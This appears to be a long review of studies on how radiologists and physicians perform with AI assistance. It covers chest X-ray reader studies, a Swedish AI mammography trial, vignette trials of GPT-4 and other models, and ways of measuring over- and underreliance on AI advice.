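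An experiment first published in 2023 had far more participants, with 227 radiologists judging chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, latest version 2026). Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read images remotely for US hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each possible finding. The results therefore concern an older and narrower kind of AI than hospitals can buy now.

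Radiologists normally also have some clinical history for the patient, such as symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. Agarwal and colleagues varied this history separately from the AI, which gave four conditions: the X-ray alone, with AI, with the history, and with both.

They used three designs because each has a different weakness:

- In the first, 159 radiologists judged 60 patients each, 15 in every condition, and never saw a patient twice. Memory could not affect the results, but nobody judged the same patient with and without AI.
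- In the second, 33 radiologists judged 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. The washout seems to have worked. Radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it in an earlier session.
- In the third, 35 radiologists judged 50 patients without AI and then again with it. Nobody could remember an AI prediction during the unaided reading, but a second look might have helped by itself.

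Five experienced chest radiologists from another hospital provided the reference. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. This measures agreement with experts, which is not quite the same as being correct, but many findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test. The experts had the clinical history, so the reference may have favoured participants who had it too.

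The main analysis covered two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. CheXpert alone had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to the AI's but did not significantly improve their average performance. Seeing the clinical history reduced the average distance between their probabilities and the reference by 4%. This gain was significant but small, since the distance was only about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Radiologists spent an average of 2.8 minutes per patient, and the AI predictions made them about 4% slower.

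The average combines effects in opposite directions. Radiologists did better with AI when it was confident that a finding was absent and worse when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. AI also seemed to help radiologists who had been unsure and harm those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This second pattern is less certain, because radiologists who happened to give an unusually good answer the first time would tend to do worse on a second reading even without AI.

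### Counting the same evidence twice

Participants stated their probabilities on a slider, so Agarwal and colleagues could compare them with the ideal probabilities given by Bayes' rule. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the odds of disease before new evidence by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times as common the evidence is among patients with the disease as among those without it.

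Suppose 20% of patients have pneumonia, so the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. The odds become 4 to 4, a probability of 50%. The AI then flags the X-ray, and its flags are also four times as common in patients with pneumonia. If the AI flagged the X-ray because of the same shadow, the flag adds no information and the probability should stay at 50%. A radiologist who treats the flag as independent evidence multiplies the odds by four again, which gives 4 to 1, or 80%.

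Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists actually combined the two sources with this equation:

log odds with AI = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log odds without AI

An ideal reasoner has b and d equal to 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for what the reasoner has already seen. The model that best fitted the radiologists had b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, with a likelihood ratio that did not account for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and counted shared evidence twice.

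These two errors do not simply cancel. In the example, a weight of 0.26 turns the factor of 4 into 4^0.26, or about 1.43, and the radiologist ends at 59%. If the AI reacted to the same shadow as the radiologist, the right answer is 50%, so 59% is too high. If the AI detected something separate that the radiologist had missed, the right answer is 80%, so 59% is too low. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more would reduce the underestimate in the second case but increase the overestimate in the first.

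Double counting can move people in the wrong direction. An AI prediction of 30% is above the 20% base rate, so by itself it is weak evidence for pneumonia. But if a radiologist estimates a 50% chance because of a shadow, and the AI has processed the same shadow and still predicts only 30%, the prediction may be a reason to lower the estimate. When the AI predicted between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, while an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

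The estimates come from the 68 radiologists who judged the same patients with and without AI. The researchers used the radiologists' unaided answers as a proxy for what they had seen, and a separate statistical model estimated the best possible answer from these and the AI's predictions. This works only if the unaided answers capture all the relevant overlap with the AI's predictions, which nobody can check directly. The researchers also did not preregister this part of the analysis. They tested a simpler explanation, that radiologists report the higher of their own probability and the AI's, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed finding. That can't explain why the radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

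Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. The participants saw 50 example predictions beforehand but had no extended practice with the tool, so the experiment does not show how much training would help.

### Which radiologists gain

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) used data from 140 of the participants, covering 15 findings, to test whether they could predict which radiologists AI would help. On a 100-point scale, the effect of AI on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. Without AI, average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging and earlier use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

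Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from AI either. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the benefit of AI on another, and found no significant link between the two. When they used the same patients for both, the link was strong and highly significant (p < 0.001), but regression to the mean can produce such a link even if the AI has no effect. Suppose two radiologists each get 80% of cases right in the long run, but by luck one scores 70% without AI and the other 90%. With an AI that has no effect, both should score about 80%, so the "weaker" one will seem to gain 10 points and the "stronger" one to lose 10.

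The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered more. On average, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points when the prediction was within 20 points of the reference, but rose by 17 points when it was off by more than 80. Such bad predictions were rare (371 assessments, compared with about 176,000 in the most accurate group), but the radiologists evidently could not always recognise them.

The economist Daniel Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) partly revises the finding about skill. It used all 227 radiologists and considered accuracy together with calibration, meaning how closely people's average confidence matches their accuracy. Less accurate radiologists gained more from AI than others with similar calibration, and better calibrated radiologists gained more than others with similar accuracy. A difference of one standard deviation in either measure was associated with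 a difference in gain of between half and three quarters of a percentage point. That matters because the average gain was only 0.5 points, from 90.1% to 90.6% accuracy across the 15 findings. But it's too early to choose who gets AI on this basis, because neither link was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists or in the first design alone, and two other measures of calibration gave no significant result.

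### Faster reading of bone and joint X-rays

*Real-world clinical impact of three commercial AI algorithms on musculoskeletal radiography interpretation* (Prucker, Lemke and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI tools that hospitals can buy. Two radiologists, with four and five years of experience, read X-rays from 1,037 routine bone and joint examinations from early 2025. They read them first without AI and then with each tool in random order, waiting 14 days between readings.

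Accuracy hardly changed with AI. For fractures, one reader's AUC was 96.5% without AI and between 96.3% and 96.5% with it, and the other's rose from 95.4% to 96.0%, which was not significant. Both readers were faster and more confident with AI. The median reading time fell from 34 seconds to between 21 and 25 for one reader, and from 30 to between 21 and 26 for the other. One reader also recommended fewer additional CT scans, 22 or 23 instead of 33.

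Accuracy understandably did not improve, since both radiologists were already close to the maximum and the tools were less accurate than they were. Luiken, Lemke and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of commercial AI algorithms for the detection of fractures*, tested the same three products at a Munich hospital, on the same number of patients from the same months, and found AUCs between 77% and 85% for fractures. Reassuringly, the weaker advice did not make the two radiologists less accurate.

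The saving in time is harder to interpret. The unaided reading always came first, and the radiologists were seeing each X-ray for the fourth time when they used the last tool. Two weeks may be enough to forget most ordinary X-rays, but practice with the task would still have made the later readings faster. The study also had only two readers, so its results can't be assumed to hold for other radiologists, however many X-rays the two read.

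A similar study of chest X-rays provides some support. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes how five Munich radiologists read images from 1,200 consecutive patients, once unaided and once with each of four commercial tools. Again, reading was faster with the tools, but none consistently improved accuracy, and some led to more false alarms.

### A Swedish trial with 106,000 women

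Neither Munich study could show whether patients were better off. To show that, researchers have to use the AI in patients' actual care and then wait for the outcomes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of such a trial in Swedish breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 53,000 women to screening with AI and about 53,000 to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

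According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Most reader studies test only something like this second function.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Some of these were visible on the earlier mammogram and others grew later. They are a better test than agreement with an expert panel, because a later diagnosis shows that screening did not catch the cancer. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. The 12% difference was not statistically significant, but the trial met its goal of showing non-inferiority, meaning that the new procedure is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance.

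Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Both arms correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, and the radiologists had less reading to do with AI.

Together with the interval cancers, these percentages imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. That is nearly 80 more cancers found, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The two numbers should be closer if all the additional cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years. Chance may account for part of the gap. Some of the additional cancers may also grow very slowly. Finding these early could still help if they would have appeared much later, but if they would never have appeared, the women had treatment they didn't need. The types of interval cancer are more encouraging. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall,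 2026) reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers with AI, and there were also fewer large ones.

The trial tested a new reading procedure as well as a model. It used the risk score to assign second readings to the mammograms where another look was most likely to find something. The AI's marks may have drawn attention to spots that both radiologists would otherwise have missed. Radiologists who knew that a mammogram had a high score may also have been more willing to report a cancer, just as people in search tasks report more targets when targets are common. Separating these effects would have required more arms, such as one in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the AI's marks. A hospital that buys the same software but keeps its old procedure can't assume it will get the same results.

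### What stored images leave out

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the Swedish women had cancer, even counting the interval cancers. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a reader study from Singapore, 250 of the 500 cases were malignant. Researchers enrich their samples because 500 ordinary mammograms would contain only three or four cancers. But reading an enriched set feels very different, because far fewer of the alarms are false. At the accuracy of the Swedish AI arm, a radiologist reading the Singapore set would raise about 200 correct alarms and 4 false ones, compared with about 340 correct and 790 false in Sweden. A reader study with an enriched sample can still compare two conditions fairly if AI has the same effect whether cancer is common or rare, but it can't show whether it does. The Munich studies largely avoided this problem by taking patients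 as they came.

Readers of stored images also know that their answers will not affect anyone. In practice, a false alarm brings a patient back for more tests and a missed cancer delays treatment. Agarwal and colleagues have some evidence that this difference matters less for skill and effort than one might fear. Offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, and participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally reported on the same patients. These results are weaker evidence about how readily radiologists order further tests, and the CT scans that one Munich radiologist no longer recommended are only weak evidence that a hospital would do fewer of them.

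Most reader studies end before participants have much experience with the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced a tool that detects blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned when the tool was right, or become less critical of it. Patient mortality did not change, but because the tool was not randomly assigned, it is hard to tell what mortality would have been without it.

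## Physicians solving written cases with a language model

Unlike radiologists, who interpret images, most doctors work from the patient's account, the physical examination and laboratory results, all of which researchers can put in writing. In a vignette trial, physicians read such written cases and write down a diagnosis or a plan, some with an AI tool and some without. Trials of language models since 2023 have found anything from no gain in accuracy to a gain of 27.5 percentage points. Bentegeac and colleagues cite the largest gain from a trial in a lower-middle-income country, where the physicians had first taken a course on AI. Differences between the models explain only part of this range, which also depends on the cases, the scoring, the procedure and the resources available to the physicians without AI.

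### How researchers build a vignette trial

For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) started with 105 cases based on real patients, taken from a 1994 study of diagnostic software. Nobody had released the cases publicly, so a language model could not have learned the answers in training. Four physicians each read at least 50 of them. They looked for a broad mix of diseases and left out very rare ones and simple cases with few plausible diagnoses. In pilot sessions nobody finished more than six cases in an hour, so the trial used six. The researchers also replaced terms that would give a diagnosis away, such as changing "livedo reticularis" to a purple, red, lacy rash.

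The next step is a rubric, a list of what earns points. Many studies only check whether the diagnosis is right, which reveals little about the reasoning behind it. Goh and colleagues asked physicians for three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The final diagnosis was worth only 2 of the 19 points. A physician who got it wrong but earned every other point would still score 89%, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that 90% of the diagnoses were right.

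Two physicians graded each answer independently, without knowing which arm it came from, and discussed any scores that differed by more than 10%. They also graded answers that GPT-4 had written alone, mixed in with the others. Blinding keeps graders from favouring one arm, although a chatbot's writing style may sometimes reveal the arm. The graders' agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

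Finally, researchers decide what the control group may use. Goh and colleagues let both groups consult their normal references, such as Google and UpToDate, an online reference work for clinicians, but barred the control group from using language models. The trial therefore measured what GPT-4 adds to the tools doctors already have. A trial that gave the control group no references would instead compare the AI with unaided doctors, and the AI would usually look more useful.

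### One case and its 23 points

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial of treatment decisions and includes a sample case with its rubric and two physicians' answers. A 72-year-old woman with diabetes and poorly controlled high blood pressure is recovering from emergency gallbladder surgery. The next day, her heart monitor records three episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke. Each lasts no more than 20 seconds, and she has no symptoms. On the fourth day, she has a two-hour episode.

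| Question | What earns points | Maximum | Weaker answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you add after the first episodes? | Thyroid test (1), low-dose drug to prevent clots (1), up to two others, such as a heart ultrasound (2) | 4 | 1 |
| Would you start a full-dose blood thinner after the long episode, and what would influence you? | Yes (2), the patient's preferences (2), a stroke-risk score (2), up to three others, such as bleeding risk (3) | 9 | 0 |
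| Which blood thinner would be best? | Apixaban or a similar drug (3), or standard heparin (1) | 3 | 3 |
| Would you send her home with a heart monitor, which type, and how would you use it? | Yes (1), a suitable type (1), reasons for the choice (2), uses of the result (3) | 7 | 4 |

The weaker answer received 8 points, and the last column shows the breakdown from applying the rubric. This physician asked for a heart ultrasound, which earned 1 point. The physician decided against a blood thinner because of the recent surgery and the length of the episodes. The factors the physician listed for that decision, such as medical history and activity level, were too general to count. The choices of drug and monitor both earned full marks. The stronger answer scored 21. That physician started the blood thinner, calculated the stroke risk, and mentioned the patient's willingness to take the drug,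 its cost and her risk of bleeding.

The two physicians chose the same type of monitor, and both named apixaban. Their scores differed by 13 points, but only 2 of those were for the decision to start treatment. Most of the others were for considerations that the weaker answer did not mention, and a physician who thinks of the patient's preferences but doesn't write them down gets no points for them. The researchers chose cases that have no clear right answer, yet the rubric gives points for the treatment decision only if the physician starts the blood thinner.

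The rubric doesn't deduct points for mistakes either. GPT-4's own answer to this case justified choosing apixaban partly by the patient's stable, mild kidney disease, which isn't in the case, but naming the drug still qualified for 3 points. The answer lost the 2 points for the treatment decision because it left that decision open until more information was available.

*Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a protocol for a study of how models reason, notes that researchers develop a new rubric for each study. Readers therefore cannot tell from a score of 76% in one trial and 43% in another which physicians did better.

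### GPT-4 beat the physicians who used it

Goh and colleagues ran their diagnostic trial in late 2023 with 50 physicians, about half of them still in training. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do, but it shaped most of the trials that followed.

The median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Adjusted for differences between physicians and between cases, the gain was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Physicians with GPT-4 also had 1.9 times the odds of a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct, but the interval (0.9 to 4.0) included no difference. They took 82 seconds less per case, which was not statistically significant.

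GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and an adjusted lead of 16 points over the control group. The interval for that lead is wide, from 2 to 30 points, because the estimate comes from only three attempts at each of the six cases. "Alone" is also slightly misleading, because the researchers had refined their instructions to the model over several rounds and gave it the whole case each time. The physicians had no training in writing such instructions, and 9 of the 25 in the GPT-4 arm had used the model at most once before.

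Goh and colleagues suggest that better instructions might have closed the gap. Physicians may also have settled on a diagnosis early and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not test these explanations.

Later evidence gives more support to dismissal than to poor instructions. In *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026) describe an analysis of physicians' chat logs. Some physicians had pasted in the entire case, while others copied parts of it, wrote a summary or typed short searches, and no approach was associated with higher scores. This is weak evidence, since the physicians chose their own approach. The kidney trial provides more direct evidence because Bentegeac and colleagues showed every clinician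 in the AI arm a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, so nobody could get a worse answer by writing a poor prompt. The clinicians still left more than half of their correctable errors uncorrected. Poor instructions may have contributed in 2023, but physicians can clearly fail to benefit from a good answer they have been shown.

### Management decisions: a gain that took longer

The trial that included the woman with atrial fibrillation tested management, meaning decisions about tests and treatment. Its 92 physicians had an hour for five cases. They received new information in stages and could not change earlier answers. For each case, a group of five, including two generalists and two specialists in the relevant field, revised the rubric until they agreed on it.

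In Goh and colleagues' management trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored an average of 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those with their usual references. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). The rubrics listed every reasonable consideration, and nobody was likely to write them all down, so these low scores are not failing grades. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it.

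The assisted physicians also spent about 119 seconds longer on each case, and longer answers tended to score higher. Either could explain the gain without any improvement in judgement, so the researchers adjusted for both:

| Adjustment | Gain with GPT-4 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None for time or length | 6.5 points | 2.7 to 10.2 |
| Time spent | 5.4 points | 1.7 to 9.0 |
| Length of answer | 3.7 points | 0.7 to 6.7 |
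| Time and length | 3.3 points | 0.4 to 6.1 |

About half the gain remains after both adjustments. The other half may also be real. If GPT-4's output leads a physician to ask what the patient wants, the answer gets longer and the plan gets better. But physicians could also have added text from GPT-4 that earned points without changing what they would do for a patient, and adjusting for length can't distinguish the two. Goh and colleagues propose another study arm in which physicians pause and reconsider without AI, which would show how much of the benefit comes from thinking for longer.

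One blinded reviewer also rated how much harm each response might cause, and judged that 7.7% of responses with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those without it could lead to severe harm. By this one reviewer's ratings, the higher scores with GPT-4 did not come with fewer dangerous answers.

The two trials' confidence intervals overlap, and a true gain of 4 or 5 points in both management and diagnosis would be consistent with the results. The trials also differed in their cases, their scoring and how physicians received information, so they don't establish that GPT-4 helped with management but not with diagnosis.

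### ALLIANCE: a tool no more accurate than its users

The ALLIANCE trial, which Kremer and colleagues released in August 2026, also found no gain in accuracy, but probably for a different reason. It tested Prof. Valmed, a language model sold for medical use in the European Union since 2025. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians from Germany and Norway took part, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, who treat joint diseases and many immune disorders. They worked on three cases from published reports: Cogan syndrome, dermatomyositis and familial Mediterranean fever. According to the trial's registration, listed by Syfrah, the control group could use any resource except language models.

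Physicians in both arms first answered without help and then again with their assigned resources. The table shows how often their leading diagnosis was correct.

| | Before | After | Mean time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | 94 s |
| With usual resources | 23.3% | 35.0% | 206 s |

Physicians were 50% more accurate with the tool, but the control group improved just as much by looking things up. The first row alone would therefore overstate the tool's benefit.

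Prof. Valmed alone also had the correct leading diagnosis 33.3% of the time, so even physicians in ALLIANCE who adopted its every suggestion would have done no better than the control group. In the 2023 diagnostic trial, by contrast, GPT-4 did much better than the physicians, but they gained little from using it. Training physicians to trust the tool or question it more skilfully might have helped in 2023 but would probably have achieved little in ALLIANCE, where the obvious remedy is a more accurate tool.

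Equal averages don't rule out a benefit. If the tool and the physicians had solved different cases, a physician who always recognised the better answer could have beaten both. There is a hint of this in the looser measure, which counted a case as solved if any of up to three diagnoses was correct. Physicians with the tool solved 49.2% of cases and those without it 39.2%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.291).

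The study also used only three cases, so a score of one third could mean that the tool recognised one disease and missed the other two. Recruiting more physicians would not show how the tool performs on other diseases, just as adding images to a radiology study cannot make up for having too few readers.

The clearest benefit was that physicians using Prof. Valmed took less than half as long as the control group, which could matter in a busy clinic if accuracy holds up. But with about 120 answers in each arm, the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, so the trial can't show that the faster answers were equally good. Physicians using the tool also became overconfident. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy was 33%. MedPage Today describes the same pattern in the control group, so the tool is not the only cause.

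### Changing the order of work

Physicians who use a good model poorly might do better with a different procedure. *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with the same six cases and 19-point scoring as the 2023 diagnostic trial. It also used GPT-4, but with standing instructions to work with the physician in a fixed routine. The physician and the model each assessed the case. The model then set out where they agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis and invited discussion.

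The 70 physicians followed one of two sequences. In the AI-first arm, they pasted in the case and saw the model's analysis before writing their own. In the AI-second arm, they answered using their usual references, pasted in the case and their answer, and then kept or revised it. Average scores were 85% with AI first and 82% with AI second, compared with 75% for usual references alone. The 3-point difference between the two sequences was not significant.

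The AI alone had a mean score of 87%, only 2 points above the AI-first arm. The abstract gives 90%, which makes the AI seem well ahead of both arms, but that figure is close to its median of 89.5%, while the physicians' scores are means.

The trial had no separate control group, so Everett and colleagues took the 75% baseline from the first answers in the AI-second arm. The gain in that arm is therefore a before-and-after comparison, which can exaggerate the effect of AI, as it did in the kidney trial and ALLIANCE. The risk is smaller here because the physicians had already used their references for the first answer, and their 75% is close to the 74% of the 2023 control group. The AI-first result, by contrast, compares randomised groups, although randomising whole sessions of up to five physicians made it less precise.

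Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2023 trial to the new procedure, because GPT-4's score without physicians had barely changed. That is plausible, but this time a facilitator also demonstrated how to paste in the whole case, and more of the physicians regularly used AI. An arm with ordinary GPT-4 would have separated these effects. Discussion with the model was probably not essential, since 14 of the 43 physicians in the AI-second arm wrote nothing to it beyond the required input, and all 14 still changed their answers.

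The order did matter for the final diagnosis and next steps, where the AI-first arm scored 8.9 points higher. One possible reason is that the physicians' answers influenced the model. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answer, but it evidently did not. In a sample of AI-second cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model had not seen the physician's answer, its list matched a physician's three diagnoses only 3% of the time. Many of the model's second opinions therefore partly repeated the physician's. A developer could avoid this by having the software produce its analysis before it receives the physician's answer, and showing the analysis only after the physician has answered.

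With the second opinion, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

### Fixed suggestions and live suggestions

Bentegeac and colleagues also had clinicians commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, but the clinicians could not discuss the suggestion with the model. They revised 47.4% of their answers. Only 1 of 69 correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion, so the large gain in accuracy came with little harm. Writing an answer first may have protected the clinicians by giving them something to compare the suggestion with. However, they were unpaid volunteers and may have been unusually interested in the subject.

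In everyday practice, physicians have to gather the facts of a case themselves. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to these conditions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, played by a voice version of the language model GPT-4o. The simulated patient answered only what the doctor asked. It could report the results of a physical examination or a simple test available in a doctor's office, but refused requests for scans and laboratory tests.

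The study randomly assigned each consultation to be held with or without suggestions from a commercial assistant. The assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, further questions and examinations. It had no access to the written case, so its suggestions depended on what the doctor found out. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their leading diagnosis was correct in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but this difference was not significant. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant. Family doctors with short appointments would notice the extra time, though an earlier correct diagnosis might save time later.

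The trial also had a way to measure overreliance. When a doctor gives the same wrong diagnosis as the AI, the AI may have misled the doctor, or both may have made a natural mistake. Cusacovich and colleagues therefore ran the assistant during the unassisted consultations too, but hid its suggestions. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' leading diagnosis matched the AI's in 38.8% of unassisted consultations and 55.8% of assisted ones. So most of the agreement would have occurred without the AI's suggestions. The 17-point difference could be overreliance, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

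### What the control group could use

Of the six trials in the table below, gains were largest in the kidney trial and the simulated consultations. In both, the doctors without AI had no other resources.

| Trial | Measure | Resources without AI | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2023 | Median rubric score | Usual references | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, 2023–24 | Mean rubric score | Usual references | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
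| ALLIANCE | Leading diagnosis correct | Any except language models | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Collaborative GPT-4 | Mean rubric score | Usual references | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
| Kidney disease | Correct diagnosis in top three | None | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Simulated consultations | Correct diagnosis in top three | None | 62.3% | 74.6% | No separate arm |

The measures differ, so the gains are not strictly comparable. But the ALLIANCE control group improved by nearly 12 points with ordinary references, about as much as the whole benefit in the simulated consultations. Some of the gain in both trials would probably disappear if their control groups could look things up. Bentegeac and colleagues acknowledge this, and Cusacovich and colleagues state that their comparison does not represent usual care. However, a doctor may have no time to search during a consultation,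 so an unaided control group is less artificial there than for written cases.

AI can help even when the control group has reference materials. Barone and colleagues describe a study of 20 clinicians and 302 published cases that compared AMIE, a medical language model from Google, with ordinary search tools. Clinicians included the correct diagnosis in their top ten in 51.7% of cases with AMIE and 44.4% with search. Feuerriegel (2025) also reports a small average benefit in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, a pooled analysis of 15 studies.

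### What vignettes leave out

Whoever writes a vignette has already found and selected the relevant facts, which is much of a doctor's work. The case of the woman with atrial fibrillation lists her relevant illnesses, the length of each episode and the important test results in a few paragraphs. On a ward, someone would have to find these facts among pages of irrelevant notes, ask about the missing ones and notice any that were wrong. Language models do well with tidy summaries, and their lead over physicians may shrink when the information is messy. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, which found that the models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

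Vignettes also remove time as a source of information. A family doctor who is unsure can order a test or ask the patient to come back next week, but in most of these trials the physician had to answer from what was on the page. Researchers also deliberately choose difficult cases. A tool that helps with those may add little in ordinary practice, where most diagnoses are easier, and could do harm by suggesting rare diseases and unnecessary tests. No patient receives the treatment, so a better score can't show that anyone would be healthier.

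Researchers still use vignettes because they allow comparisons that are very hard to make in a clinic. Every physician and the AI can judge the same patient. The correct diagnosis is known, whereas in practice it may emerge months later or never. A few cases can cover diseases that a doctor might otherwise see once in a career. The trials are also quick and cheap. Goh and colleagues collected the data for their diagnostic trial in a month, paying each physician up to $200 for an hour's work. They also kept the cases private, so Everett and colleagues could reuse them a year later to test a new procedure against a known baseline.

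Vignettes also let researchers test dangerous situations safely. Giving doctors false advice about a real patient to see whether they follow it would be unethical, but researchers can do this with written cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* put deliberate errors in the AI's recommendations for half of its vignettes.

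## Physicians given wrong AI advice on purpose

A decision aid can raise average accuracy and still make some decisions worse. If it gives good advice on 90 cases and bad advice on 10, it may improve more decisions than it spoils, and the average shows only the net gain. Several research teams have deliberately included errors in the advice to find out what physicians do when it is wrong.

### Measuring reliance

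To measure overreliance (following wrong advice) or underreliance (rejecting right advice, as clinicians in Kenya did when they ignored sound alerts), researchers need to know what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme with four outcomes, which applies only when the first decision and the advice differ:

| First decision | AI advice | Person keeps the decision | Person switches to the advice |
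|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Underreliance | Correct AI reliance |

The overreliance rate is the share of first-row cases in which the person switches, and the underreliance rate is the share of second-row cases in which the person doesn't.

Suppose two groups of physicians each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, first alone and then with an AI that is right 80 times. Both groups get 70 right alone. One group trusts the AI and the other is cautious.

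| First decision and advice | Cases | Right in the end, trusting group | Right in the end, cautious group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Only the physician right | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 78 |

Both groups improve from 70% to 78%. But the trusting group has an overreliance rate of 80% (8 of 10) and an underreliance rate of 20% (4 of 20), while the cautious group's rates are 0% and 60%. This difference matters if the AI becomes less accurate. Suppose a hospital with different patients starts using the AI, and it is right in only 60 cases. Now only the AI is right in 10 cases, and only the physician is right in 20. At the same rates of reliance, the trusting group falls to 62%, below the 70% it achieved alone, while the cautious group reaches 74%.

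Agreement with the AI is a poor substitute for these rates because it includes answers that matched the AI's before anyone saw the advice. In the first hospital, the cautious group's final answers match the AI's in 78 cases, but 70 of those already matched beforehand. The rate at which people follow an AI also doesn't show whether they follow it at the right times. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. Their accuracy can range from 33.3%, if they override the AI only when it is right, to 100%, if they override it only when it is wrong.

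Researchers have not settled on one measure of reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies, of which 16 reported accuracy and 8 reported agreement. About half defined overreliance loosely, as any wrong final decision that matches wrong advice. That definition also counts people who had made the same mistake before they saw the advice.

By the stricter definition, the clinicians in the kidney trial resembled the cautious group. Their underreliance rate was 52% and their overreliance rate about 1%.

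The kidney trial could measure these rates because the clinicians answered each case twice. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) used the same approach with 372 Danish primary care physicians, who made decisions about urinary tract infections before and after seeing a diagnostic signal. However, most software shows its advice first, and writing down an answer may make people more willing to defend it. A planted-error trial can omit the first answer because physicians are randomly assigned wrong or sound advice on each case, so the two groups can be compared on the same case.

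### Errors in three of six cases

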